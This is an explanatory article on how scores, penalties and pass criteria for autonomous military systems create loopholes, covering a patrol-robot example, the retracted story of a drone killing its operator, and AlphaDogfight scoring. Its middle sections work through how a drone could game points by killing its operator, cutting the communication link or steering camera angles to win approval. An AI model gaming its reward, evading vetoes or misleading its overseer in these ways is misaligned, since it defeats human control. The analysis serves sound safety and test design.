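# Scoring autonomous systems in military simulations and test harnesses: points, penalties, pass criteria and their loopholes

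## What does a score do in a test of an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions once started, such as an uncrewed aircraft, a driverless truck or a software agent that defends a network. Engineers usually test one by running it through many scenarios, most of them simulated, and turning its behaviour into a number. The software and procedures that do this are called a test harness. Testers then judge the system by this number, called its evaluation score.

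*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) is a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. It lists what any test has to identify: the tasks the system is for, outcomes that testers can measure, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of test points that supports inferences across those conditions. Porter and colleagues argue that autonomy does not change these steps but makes the standard techniques for carrying them out less effective. Most of the trouble with scores starts with the choice of a measurable outcome, although that can look like the easy step.

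### One run, from scenario to verdict

In an invented example, the owner of a fuel depot wants to test a firm's patrol robot before buying it. The depot has ten checkpoints on a loop, and one lap takes the robot 40 minutes.

A run begins with a scenario, which sets the layout of the depot, the weather, the starting point (a charging dock beside checkpoint 3) and the length of the run (two hours). The system under test is the robot's control software, and a simulator takes the place of the depot. Many times a second, the simulator receives motor commands, calculates where the robot would end up, and returns what its cameras and other sensors would register there. The harness records events in a timed log, with entries such as "minute 1: arrived at checkpoint 4". After the two hours, a scoring rule converts the log into a number. The owner's rule gives one point per checkpoint visited and deducts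 five points, a penalty, for each collision. Three laps without a collision earn 30 points. The pass criterion is the condition for acceptance, in this case an average of at least 24 points over 100 runs.

The scoring rule uses only the log, which records only the kinds of event that somebody thought to list. A robot that blocks the fire exit for two hours loses no points if nobody listed blocking the exit as an event.

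Weapon programmes have the same parts under more formal names. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires test planners to match each decision about a programme with the measures and evaluation criteria that the system must meet before it moves on to the next decision.

### Training, ranking, accepting

Engineers put scores to three uses, and a rule that serves one of them well can be useless or dangerous in another.

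The first use of a score is to train the system. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a number called the training reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The training reward may come from the same formula as the evaluation score or from a different one, so it helps to keep the two terms separate.

The outcome people want is often too rare to train on. Suppose the depot's owner wants to catch intruders, but an intruder appears in only one simulated run in 100, and an untrained robot moving haphazardly finds only one intruder in 200. The robot then earns an average of one reward per 20,000 runs, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. Engineers address this with reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards that lead towards the goal. A point per checkpoint is one such reward, since a robot that moves around the depot will come across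 more intruders. The checkpoint reward is sensible for training, but it becomes a problem when somebody reuses it as the acceptance test because the code already exists.

Using only the pass-or-fail verdict as the training reward doesn't work either. A robot with 3 points and a robot with 23 both get "fail", so the learner gets no signal that the second is much closer to passing.

A score has even less to do in a contest. The organisers of AlphaDogfight, a 2020 tournament of simulated air combat between computer programs, needed an order of finish, which they could get even if every entrant was unfit for use. Suppose one patrol robot scores 30 in every run. A faster rival scores 33 in nineteen runs out of twenty, but in the other it runs down a guard, loses five points and scores 28. The rival wins with an average of 32.75. It also easily clears the owner's pass mark, so the owner has good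 reason to add a condition about hitting guards that no number of points can offset.

Pentagon policy already separates training from acceptance for some systems. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, evaluators may not use training data to judge operational performance. They also keep an independent test set that shares no instances with the training data and that developers never see. But the manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. That gap is awkward because reinforcement learning is where the score most affects what the system becomes. The natural equivalent for reinforcement learning would be to hold back scenarios, and arguably parts of the scoring rule as well.

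Fresh scenarios would also expose a robot whose training fitted it to one depot. Such a robot can score 30 there without exploiting a loophole and still get lost in the next depot. Porter and colleagues warn that over-optimising for a specific task improves performance but makes the system harder to upgrade or move to a related task. They want testers to characterise flexibility as well as performance.

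### Performance, effectiveness and the kinds of test

A measure of performance, such as checkpoints visited per hour, describes the system itself. A measure of effectiveness describes whether the mission succeeded, for example by the share of intruders stopped before they reach the fuel tanks.

Military testers have confused measures of performance with measures of effectiveness often enough to draw an official rebuke. In January 2010, Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sent the services' test agencies a memo titled *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results*. He called it unacceptable to define mission accomplishment so narrowly that performance measures pass for effectiveness measures. He noted that a system can meet its parameters and still fail a typical crew in combat, and that a system judged "ineffective" for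 missing some of them can still measurably improve the crew's chances of doing its job.

In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) applied the distinction between performance and effectiveness to software that drafts the daily plan of air attacks. Their performance measures include the time taken to allocate aircraft and the percentage of invalid assignments. Their effectiveness measures include the percentage of targets destroyed. A third group, measures of suitability, covers how practical the software is to use, based on uptime, user ratings and fit with existing systems.

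RAND researchers also sorted 241 metrics from 30 programme announcements by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Of the performance measures, 44 percent concerned soundness (roughly, whether answers are valid) and 18 percent optimality. Only 10 percent concerned robustness, which RAND's expert panel had ranked as the most important capability. The researchers attribute this partly to an academic habit of comparing systems by accuracy, and partly to the work of testing under a range of conditions. The two team members who did the sorting disagreed widely at first, so the labels are evidently not obvious even to specialists.

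In the RAND study, Walsh and colleagues built an experimental planner and scored each plan by adding up the values of the missions it scheduled. They note that human planners also try to keep aircraft alive and to hold enough back for emergencies. A program that maximises the sum gets no credit for either. This is a fair simplification in a research model, but it would leave a gap in an acceptance test.

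GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes developmental from operational testing. In developmental testing, contractors and government give feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. In operational testing, government testers evaluate whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing deals with survivability and lethality. The defence secretary ordered a reduction in test oversight in November 2025, and GAO reported that, as of March 2026, officials planned to revise the department's weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

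The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), its general instruction on operational and live-fire testing, defines three kinds of simulation environment. In a live environment, real people operate real systems; in a virtual one, real people operate simulated systems; and in a constructive one, simulated people operate simulated systems. The patrol robot's two hours are constructive, since no person or hardware is involved. Constructive simulation can run far faster than real time, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) envisages trillions of scenarios.

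### Three ways to score without patrolling

A shortcut is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. The depot has room for three kinds.

Checkpoints 3 and 4 stand on either side of a gate, one minute apart. A robot that shuttles between them collects 120 points in two hours, four times what it would earn from three full laps, without visiting the other eight checkpoints. This is a scoring loophole, and only a change to the rule can close it. The simulator works correctly and the log is accurate, and a real robot could earn 120 points the same way in the real depot. Suppose the owner changes the rule so that a checkpoint earns another point only after the robot has visited the other nine. Shuttling then earns 2 points, and three full laps still earn 30.

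In the simulated depot, a wall stands between checkpoints 7 and 8, and driving around it takes 17 minutes. The developer drew the wall but forgot to make it solid. A robot that drives straight through reaches checkpoint 8 in one minute, which cuts its lap from 40 minutes to 24 and lets it complete five laps for 50 points. The simulator logs no collision, so the robot gets no penalty, and the improved scoring rule does not prevent this. This is a simulator exploit, which works only because the simulator models the world incorrectly. The same robot would hit the wall in the real depot.

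The last trick requires no driving. The harness keeps its list of visited checkpoints in memory, and restarting the robot's software erases the list. If the software commands forward and reverse at the same instant, it crashes and restarts, which takes 30 seconds. The harness then detects the robot at checkpoint 3, has no record of an earlier visit, and logs a new arrival. A robot that never leaves its dock can earn two points a minute this way, for a total of 240. This is a harness fault, an error in the surrounding test software or setup that lets a system earn points without doing the task.

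In doubtful cases, evaluators can tell a scoring loophole from a simulator error by asking whether the trick would still earn points in the real world with perfect record-keeping. For example, a robot might collect a checkpoint from the far side of a wall because the simulated tag reader works through concrete. If the depot's actual reader also works through concrete, the scoring rule has a loophole because it treats a tag reading as a visit. If it doesn't, the simulator is wrong.

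Who has to fix a fault depends on which of the three kinds it is, and the Pentagon's procedures address two of them. A Department of Defense instruction separates verification, checking that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, from validation, checking that it represents the real world accurately enough for its intended use. If the specification included a solid wall, verification should catch a simulated wall that isn't solid. If the specification left the wall out, the simulator could pass verification, and only a comparison with the actual depot would reveal the mistake. For faults in recording, the same instruction describes a data authentication group, which looks for anomalies in the system, the instruments, the test data and the simulation results before anyone analyses them. These checks would not necessarily catch the shuttling robot, because its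 simulation is valid and its data are authentic.

### Why an optimiser finds the gap first

A learner finds the restart trick partly because it makes so many attempts. Suppose that one run in 100,000 stumbles on the trick by chance. A tester who watches 200 runs has a 0.2 percent chance of seeing it, while a learner that trains for a million runs will hit it about ten times. Each hit produces an unusually large reward, which makes the behaviour more likely on the next attempt, so later hits depend little on chance.

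A human tester also habitually drives the robot the way a person thinks a patrol robot should move, and is unlikely to think of commanding forward and reverse together. An untrained learner does such things constantly. Its reward consists only of points, which don't show whether they came from a clever route or a broken log.

Spot checks can also miss a loophole for a purely statistical reason. A behaviour's score can be written as S = T + E, where T is what the designers would have awarded had they watched and understood everything, and E is the error. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, T lies between 0 and 30 for all of them, and E is zero for 999 and +90 for the remaining one. A tester who samples twenty behaviours at random has a 2 percent chance of including the bad one. The other 98 percent of the time, the tester will correctly report that the score tracked good patrolling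 in every case examined. An optimiser that searches all 1,000 for the highest S will pick the bad one every time. A spot check estimates the score's average accuracy, which is a poor guide to its accuracy for the highest-scoring behaviour, the one an optimiser selects.

Optimisers miss some loopholes. If a trick takes forty exact steps and earns no points until the last, trial and error may never find it, while a programmer reading the harness code could spot it in an afternoon. Anyone with the scoring rule and a map of the depot can find the shuttle between checkpoints 3 and 4 in a few minutes, without running a search.

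## Did an Air Force drone kill its operator in simulation to win points?

There is no evidence that it did. The story comes from one conference talk, and the officer who gave it withdrew the story within ten days. Many people still know it as the example of a weapon gaming its score. Anyone can use arithmetic to check the story's argument about scoring, whether or not the event happened.

### The talk and the retraction

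In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a two-day Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. He had earlier worked on a system that takes control of an F-16 to stop it flying into the ground. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), a long write-up for the society, covers his talk in a few paragraphs near the end.

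In their account, Hamilton described a simulated drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. The drone got points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from its goal. The trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, he said, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders instead.

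The write-up appeared on 26 May and attracted little notice for five days. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* dates the first viral screenshots to 31 May and the worldwide press coverage to the day after. Some posts did not mention that the alleged killing took place in a simulation. Vice, whose report was among the most widely shared, put "killed" in quotation marks on the evening of 1 June and made clear that no actual person had died. It updated the story twice more by 7.30 the next morning, first to include the Air Force's denial and then to include Hamilton's correction.

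In that correction, which the society added to its page on 2 June, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Air Force Times (2023) reported that Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also called the scenario a thought experiment and said the service had conducted no such simulation.

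Some observers found the retraction odd. Jabberwocking's blog post *When AI goes rogue* pointed out that Hamilton had talked repeatedly of "training" and "simulation", which are strange words for something that never ran. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* questioned how much a headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton commanded a test group. A denial can't settle that by itself, and *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, concedes that outsiders can't verify every simulation the Air Force or its partners may have run. Full Fact also couldn't find out where the thought experiment came from. But the claim only ever had one source, he has taken it back, and nobody has shown that the incident happened.

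### Ten targets and three vetoes

Suppose the drone faces ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator vetoes three of them. A drone that obeys destroys the other seven and scores 7, while one that ignores the vetoes destroys all ten and scores 10. If these points are the training reward, training pushes the drone towards ignoring vetoes.

Points for strikes alone don't give the drone a reason to kill its operator. If it can ignore a no-go order without penalty, it gains nothing by attacking the person who gives it. The attack helps only if a no-go locks the weapon or firing after one loses the drone a lot of points. Silence must also count as permission, an arrangement we can call default-proceed, in which the drone may strike unless somebody stops it. A drone that kills the operator before the first no-go can then strike all ten sites and score 10.

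Hamilton's account is muddled on this point. If the drone needed a human "go" for every strike, killing the operator would have left it with nothing it was allowed to shoot. The War Zone noticed a version of this problem and asked whether the software had been free to rewrite its own parameters. A default-proceed rule, under which the drone strikes unless told not to, is a simpler explanation because it requires no such ability.

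Now the trainers add a 5-point penalty for harming the operator. That route then scores 5, less than the 7 for obedience, so the penalty works. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, blocks the operator's vetoes just as well, and still earns 10. If the trainers penalize that too, the drone can fly behind a ridge where the radio doesn't reach and score 10 without attacking anything on its own side. Each route is worthwhile because it gains the three points for the vetoed sites, and penalizing one route leaves those points available by another.

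The penalty for harming the operator deters the drone only if it is larger than the number of vetoes. With N sites and v vetoes, obedience earns N − v points, while killing the operator earns N minus the penalty. With ten sites and a five-point penalty, killing the operator earns 5 points. Obedience earns 7 if the operator vetoes three sites, but only 4 if the operator vetoes six. The designers would therefore have to know the number of vetoes before the run to set a large enough penalty.

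Another fix is to award points only for strikes the operator has approved. This rule, called default-hold, treats no response as a refusal. A drone that cuts the link at the start gets no approvals and scores nothing. The table compares the rules, assuming that any attack on the operator or the link comes before the first order.

| Behaviour | One point per site | With 5 points off for harming the operator | Only approved strikes score, same penalty |
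|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ignores the vetoes, if nothing locks the weapon | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Cuts the link | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The rule in the second row still has a flaw, shown in the last column. A drone that strikes the three forbidden sites neither gains nor loses points for them, so it ties with the obedient drone at 7. The rule also needs to deduct points for every unapproved strike. With one point off for each, a drone that ignores the vetoes scores 4.

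Under default-proceed, where the drone may fire unless it receives a veto, deducting points for disobeying a veto would give it more reason to cut the link. It would lose points for firing after a no-go, but not for firing when it hadn't received one. Cutting the link is a scoring loophole, because a real drone with a broken link would earn the same ten points.

Whether a test reveals the loophole can depend on how many missiles the drone carries. A drone with ten missiles that spends one on the tower can still destroy nine sites, more than the seven it would destroy by obeying. A drone with seven missiles that does the same destroys only six, so it does better to obey. A tester who ran only the seven-missile version could see the drone obey on a thousand flights and wrongly conclude that it would always obey its operator.

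### What default-hold leaves open

When only approved strikes score, the drone has an incentive to get the operator's approval. Suppose the operator sees the sites only through the drone's camera, and vetoed three because each stands beside a clinic. A drone that approaches from a side where the clinic isn't visible may get approval and all ten points. Training would reinforce whatever camera angles tended to come before a "yes", even if the drone had no concept of lying. If a hurried operator approves more requests, training would also reinforce sending them in bunches. It would help to give the operator a second source of information, and to deduct points when a later review finds that the operator approved a strike under a false impression.

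Designers might instead try to make the drone indifferent to the operator's decision by awarding a point for each veto it obeys. An obedient drone then earns 10 points whatever the operator decides, but so does a drone that collects ten vetoes and never fires. An anonymous commenter in a Boing Boing forum thread, *In simulation, AI-enabled drone kills its human operators*, pointed out that a system could also lie to get a "don't kill" order, since doing nothing is easier than killing.

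Default-hold also lets an enemy stop the drone by jamming its radio. Under a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications could still engage targets an authorised operator had already selected, but it was not to select and engage any others. A scoring rule built on that principle would need to handle approvals that the operator later withdraws. If the operator approves all ten sites and then sees civilians arriving at three of them, a drone that loses its link before the cancellation arrives will attack all ten and score 10 instead of 7.

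The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive four months before Hamilton's talk. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written while the older directive was in force, noted that the directive never used the phrase "human in the loop", though people often assume Pentagon policy requires one. The puzzle's default-proceed assumption also has a counterpart in real doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from 2026, describes revised targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if a future system acts first and leaves the human to intervene, anyone who trains it on points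 per target will again face the choice between 7 and 10.

### What the simulator would have to contain

A simulator built to teach targeting could represent the operator as a few lines of code that return "yes" or "no", with no location and no way to be shot. For a drone to learn the behaviour in Hamilton's story, somebody would have to give the operator a position and make it possible to kill them. The operator's link to the drone would need a physical part, such as a tower, whose destruction stopped the orders. The drone's weapons would have to accept targets on its own side, and The War Zone reasonably asked why the designers would only deduct points for this when they could have blocked it. The run would also have to continue after the operator's death, or the drone would have no time to collect the extra points.

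Vetoes would have to be common enough in training, and lose the drone enough points, that its totals rose noticeably without them. Finally, the drone would have to try both attacks by chance, and how likely that is depends on how the designers set up its choices. If it picks its first target at random from a menu of twelve objects (the ten sites, the operator and the tower), it hits the tower first in one run out of twelve, and learning could follow quickly. If it has to fly for half an hour away from every site that earns points, it may never discover the attack by trial and error.

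None of these features is hard to program, but it is difficult to see how they would all get into a targeting simulator by accident. That fits a suggestion in the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* that such an experiment, if it had happened, would more likely have been a planned scenario than a drone learning for itself. It also gives some support to Hamilton's remark that nobody needed to run the experiment. A team that built in the operator, the tower and default-proceed scoring would already know the loophole was there, and running the simulation would only show how quickly a particular learner found it.

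Hamilton said the system "started realizing" that the operator was in its way, which made the drone sound more intelligent than it would need to be to act this way. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*) that surprising behaviour from reinforcement learning rarely involves a higher understanding followed by a revolt. More often, he said, the software follows its directions literally or finds a hack in its reward, like the Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing.

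### A fair warning, badly labelled

Scharre still thought it was a good thought experiment, because he wants people in the military to worry about what might go wrong. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop that it should increase confidence in the department, because it showed officials thinking about safety even before running a simulation. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, however, argued that the denial missed Hamilton's point, and that human control over a weapon is only for show once the machine can get rid of the human. The arithmetic supports this for default-proceed scoring but not for default-hold, where a drone that removes the human earns nothing.

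Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the damage was done. He told DefenseScoop that people who already distrusted the military's use of AI took the story as confirmation, and that after the retraction they said it could have happened anyway. Shanahan himself thought it couldn't have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. That last claim seems too strong, because a review can keep a badly trained weapon out of service but doesn't stop a research team from writing a bad reward into a simulator, where Hamilton set his story.

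His argument about the harm to public understanding is stronger, and a clear label would have prevented most of that harm. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) makes a similar point with a system that is tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire and starts attacking construction sites and firework displays. The paper labels this case as a scenario, whereas Hamilton said "we were training it in simulation", which gave readers good reason to believe the simulation had taken place.

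The real tests of the period got far less attention. In 2023 the Air Force was preparing Project Venom, in which human pilots would take off in six F-16s, fly them to a test area and hand control to software. In 2020 it had flown AI software aboard a U-2 spy plane, deliberately without a manual override. A spokesman said the aim was "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", according to Fortune (2020).

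## How did the AlphaDogfight contest score a dogfight, and what did that reward?

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest, in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams each wrote a program to fly an F-16 armed only with a gun against a single opponent at close range. The winning program, from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. It won mostly by flying straight at its opponents and shooting them from the front. Air Force training rules forbid these head-on attacks, but the contest's scoring rule gave them full credit.

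Lockheed Martin, the runner-up, later published the scoring formula and its own training rewards. Anyone can therefore work out which behaviour the contest favoured and where those rewards differed from the contest's score.

### Eight teams and one simulator

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Colonel Daniel Javorsek said the aim was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an AI agent could learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight. Basic fighter manoeuvres are the turns, climbs and dives a pilot uses to try to get behind an opponent and stay there. The entrants were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They competed without prize money.

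The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the events and built the simulator on JSBSim, an open-source model of aircraft flight (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Fifty times a second, the simulator could send an entrant's program the position, speed, attitude and remaining health of both aircraft, with no sensor error, and receive settings for the control surfaces and throttle. APL also wrote practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and the most advanced had learned by playing against earlier versions of itself.

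Work began in September 2019. In the first two trials, the teams fought only APL's agents. The first trial took place in November 2019 according to APL, but in October according to DARPA. The second took place in January 2020. The pandemic then delayed the final, so the organisers added a round in May in which the teams fought one another.

The final ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day the teams fought APL's agents again, and on the second they played a round robin, with starting positions that ranged from favourable to unfavourable. The top four went into a knockout on the third day, where each match consisted of 20 fights from neutral positions. Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and the other five fights ended without a kill. Heron beat Aurora 17–2 and then Lockheed 16–4.

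Heron's program then fought "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 flying hours, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The program won all five fights. A Navy squadron commander who analysed them for The War Zone counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the program and none by the pilot. Lockheed's program also beat the pilot 5–0.

### Damage by distance

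The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone that extended from its nose, and the damage depended only on distance. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the formula, where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, if d is between 500 and 3,000, and otherwise zero.

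The cone had an aperture of two degrees, or one degree on either side of the nose.

| Distance | Damage per second | Time to remove one unit of health | Width of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 1 second | 17 ft |
| 1,750 ft | 0.5 | 2 seconds | 61 ft |
| 2,750 ft | 0.1 | 10 seconds | 96 ft |

An aircraft won when its opponent's health reached zero, either because the aircraft had done enough damage or because the opponent had dropped below 1,000 feet, a simulated ground level that pilots call the hard deck. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

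The formula has no term for direction, so a second of aim from the front did as much damage as a second from behind at the same distance. Getting behind a good opponent can take several turns, but two aircraft that start on neutral terms can point at each other almost at once. Suppose they close at 1,000 feet per second and one holds its aim from 3,000 feet down to 500. In those two and a half seconds it does 1.25 units of damage, as much as it would do in the same time from 1,750 feet behind its opponent. Three quarters of the damage comes in the second half of the approach, so the rule strongly favoured a program that kept flying towards its opponent.

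The scoring also didn't account for the winner's remaining health, so a program that survived with 1 percent of its health got the same win as one that took no damage.

### The missing safety bubble

Pilots who practise dogfighting have to leave room for mistakes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), dated six weeks before the final, normally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart. Pilots must also break off any gun attack inside 9,000 feet if they are within 45 degrees of the target's nose, which is more than 135 degrees of aspect (the attacker's position measured from the target's tail). Two aircraft that meet head-on should each pass to the right, unless that would make their paths cross. The floor for unrestricted manoeuvring is 5,000 feet. The U.S. Air Force (2022) kept the 500-foot and 135-degree limits when it replaced these rules.

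The contest had no equivalent of either limit. Its scoring zone lay entirely inside 9,000 feet, so any damage from beyond 135 degrees would have broken the training rule. An aircraft did no damage inside 500 feet, but it was not penalized for flying that close, even at 50 feet. The fight also ended as soon as either aircraft's health reached zero, so a program that shot down its opponent at 500 feet did not then have to avoid the wreck or the ground.

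Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, quotes Javorsek as saying that both aircraft, including the human pilot's, "were violating routinely" the two limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes how Banger started by following the basic rules, then tried to learn from the more aggressive program in later rounds. He survived longer each time but never hit it.

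Heron's program had used the same approach against other software, recording 213 kills and 16 losses. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the program turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew directly at it and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive and highly accurate gun attacks from the front.

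### Lockheed Martin's training rewards

An untrained program almost never holds an opponent inside a two-degree cone, so Lockheed's engineers used reward shaping. They trained three flying policies, each with its own rewards and starting positions, and a fourth program that chose among them ten times a second.

These rewards depend mainly on two angles. The track angle is how far the opponent lies off the agent's nose, and the adverse angle is how far the agent lies off the opponent's tail. Both are zero when the agent is directly behind its opponent and pointing at it. When the two meet nose to nose, the track angle is zero but the adverse angle is 180 degrees.

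The policy called Control Zone learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its reward was the sum of six terms:

- a reward for relative position, which is highest when the agent is behind the opponent and pointing at it;
- a reward for closing the distance from behind, which shrinks as the gap narrows so that the agent doesn't overshoot;
- a reward for a shot, when the opponent is within one degree of the agent's nose and at a useful range;
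- a penalty when the opponent has a shot at the agent;
- a penalty for flying too low, which reaches half its maximum of 4 points at 1,300 feet, well above the real floor;
- a penalty of up to 2 points for getting too close from behind, with a threshold at about 800 feet.

Two of the printed formulas appear to have their signs reversed. As written, they would reward the agent for being under fire and penalise it for staying more than 800 feet behind its opponent. The descriptions by Pope and colleagues make clear that the opposite was intended.

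The other two policies, Aggressive Shooter and Conservative Shooter, kept the terms for shots, enemy shots and altitude. They replaced the relative position term with a penalty based only on track angle. This penalty was the angle divided by 180 degrees, with the result raised to the power 4/9. The exponent increases the reward for refining aim that is already close to the target. An agent that improves its aim from 10 degrees to 1 gains 0.18 points, compared with 0.05 without the exponent.

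The effect of the change is easiest to see in four positions, calculated here from the published formulas.

| Position | Relative-position term (Control Zone) | Track-angle term (both shooters) |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| Tail to tail | 0 | −1 |
| Opponent behind, pointing at the agent | −1 | −1 |

Control Zone is scored as badly for meeting its opponent nose to nose as for having the opponent on its tail. The shooters' track-angle term has a maximum of zero, which they can reach as easily from the front as from behind. A shooter that starts on neutral terms therefore has no reason to spend a minute getting behind its opponent when it can turn and point at it. Pope and colleagues report that both shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

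The shooters still lost points when the opponent aimed back. In an even head-on exchange, the reward for a shot and the penalty for an enemy shot nearly cancel at most ranges, so the aircraft that aims slightly better has the advantage.

DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. Lockheed's head-on attackers don't seem to be an example, since the engineers kept them on purpose and used Control Zone alongside them. The shaping also seems to have helped. In 300 test fights, a version whose selector learned only from the two shot terms won 91 more than it lost. The version Lockheed entered, which also had the track-angle and altitude terms, won 134 more than it lost. The comparison is imperfect because one of the underlying policies had trained a week longer in the weaker version.

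### Breaking off at 800 feet

Lockheed's agent lost most of its fights in the final during the first nose-to-nose exchange. Heron's aircraft usually survived with little health left. Lockheed scored 7 percent more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Pope and colleagues also noticed that their agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking.

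The damage formula shows how much an aircraft lost by turning away early. Take the earlier pass at 1,000 feet per second, and suppose each aircraft starts with one unit of health and aims perfectly. By 800 feet, each has lost 0.97 units. If one then turns away, it gives up 23 percent of the damage available in a full pass. The other destroys it and wins by holding its aim for another 36 feet, or about four hundredths of a second.

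Pope and colleagues suspect that their training method caused the habit. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer and provide more examples of shooting. With ten units of health, the pass above would remove only an eighth, and a good position for the next pass would matter more than a few extra hits. The agent also couldn't observe how much health its opponent had left, so it couldn't tell when it was about to win.

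The published rewards suggest a further cause. Lockheed's reward for a shot fell at close range, to half its full value at 1,000 feet and about 2 percent at 800, while the penalty for being aimed at stayed almost at full strength. If the printed formula is right, an agent that stayed nose to nose inside 800 feet could lose a lot of training reward and gain hardly any, so it had good reason to turn away, even though the contest gave the most damage at that range.

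A similar mismatch existed at long range. The Conservative Shooter and the selector each got the same reward for a shot at 2,700 feet as for one at 1,200 feet, but the contest gave 0.12 units of damage per second at 2,700 feet and 0.72 at 1,200. That fits Lockheed's pattern of more hits with less effect. Pope and colleagues describe the selector's main rewards as resembling the contest's damage calculation, but the resemblance is much closer for aim than for distance. Someone could have found this difference before training by comparing the reward and damage formulas.

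Aim also mattered. Benjamin Bell, who led Heron's development, told Aviation Week that Heron won many of the exchanges with Lockheed because Lockheed's nose kept drifting off target for fractions of a second. Heron's program adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, against roughly 50 for many competitors, and Bell thought this made its flying smoother. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president described a "relatively simple" reward scheme and practice equal to 31 years of flight. So the gap in Lockheed's rewards was probably not the only reason it lost, though it is the easiest one to see in the formulas.

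### Flying into the floor

Heron's agents also broke the hard deck, or altitude floor. Bell said that in earlier trials they did so almost half the time when they were on the defensive.

The scoring rule may have contributed to this. A crash and a shoot-down both counted as one loss, so a program about to be shot down had nothing more to lose by diving. The agents also flew badly at first. By Bell's account, Heron's could hardly fly a week before the first trial, and some of those dives were surely mistakes.

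For the final, Heron's team mainly aimed to avoid any floor violations. Banger tested the fix in the fifth fight by taking the combat down to the minimum altitude. The program stayed above the floor and won. Not every team had solved the problem, and one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day.

Lockheed's penalty began to grow while the aircraft was still above 1,300 feet, which gave its agent time to pull up. In the 300 test fights, the version Lockheed entered never lost by going below the altitude floor, and 8 of its 191 wins came from opponents doing so. An agent that flies a real aircraft needs more than a good record of avoiding the floor in simulation, and real flights were not far off. Fortune (2024) reported that an experimental jet called Vista flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023.

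### Loophole or tactic?

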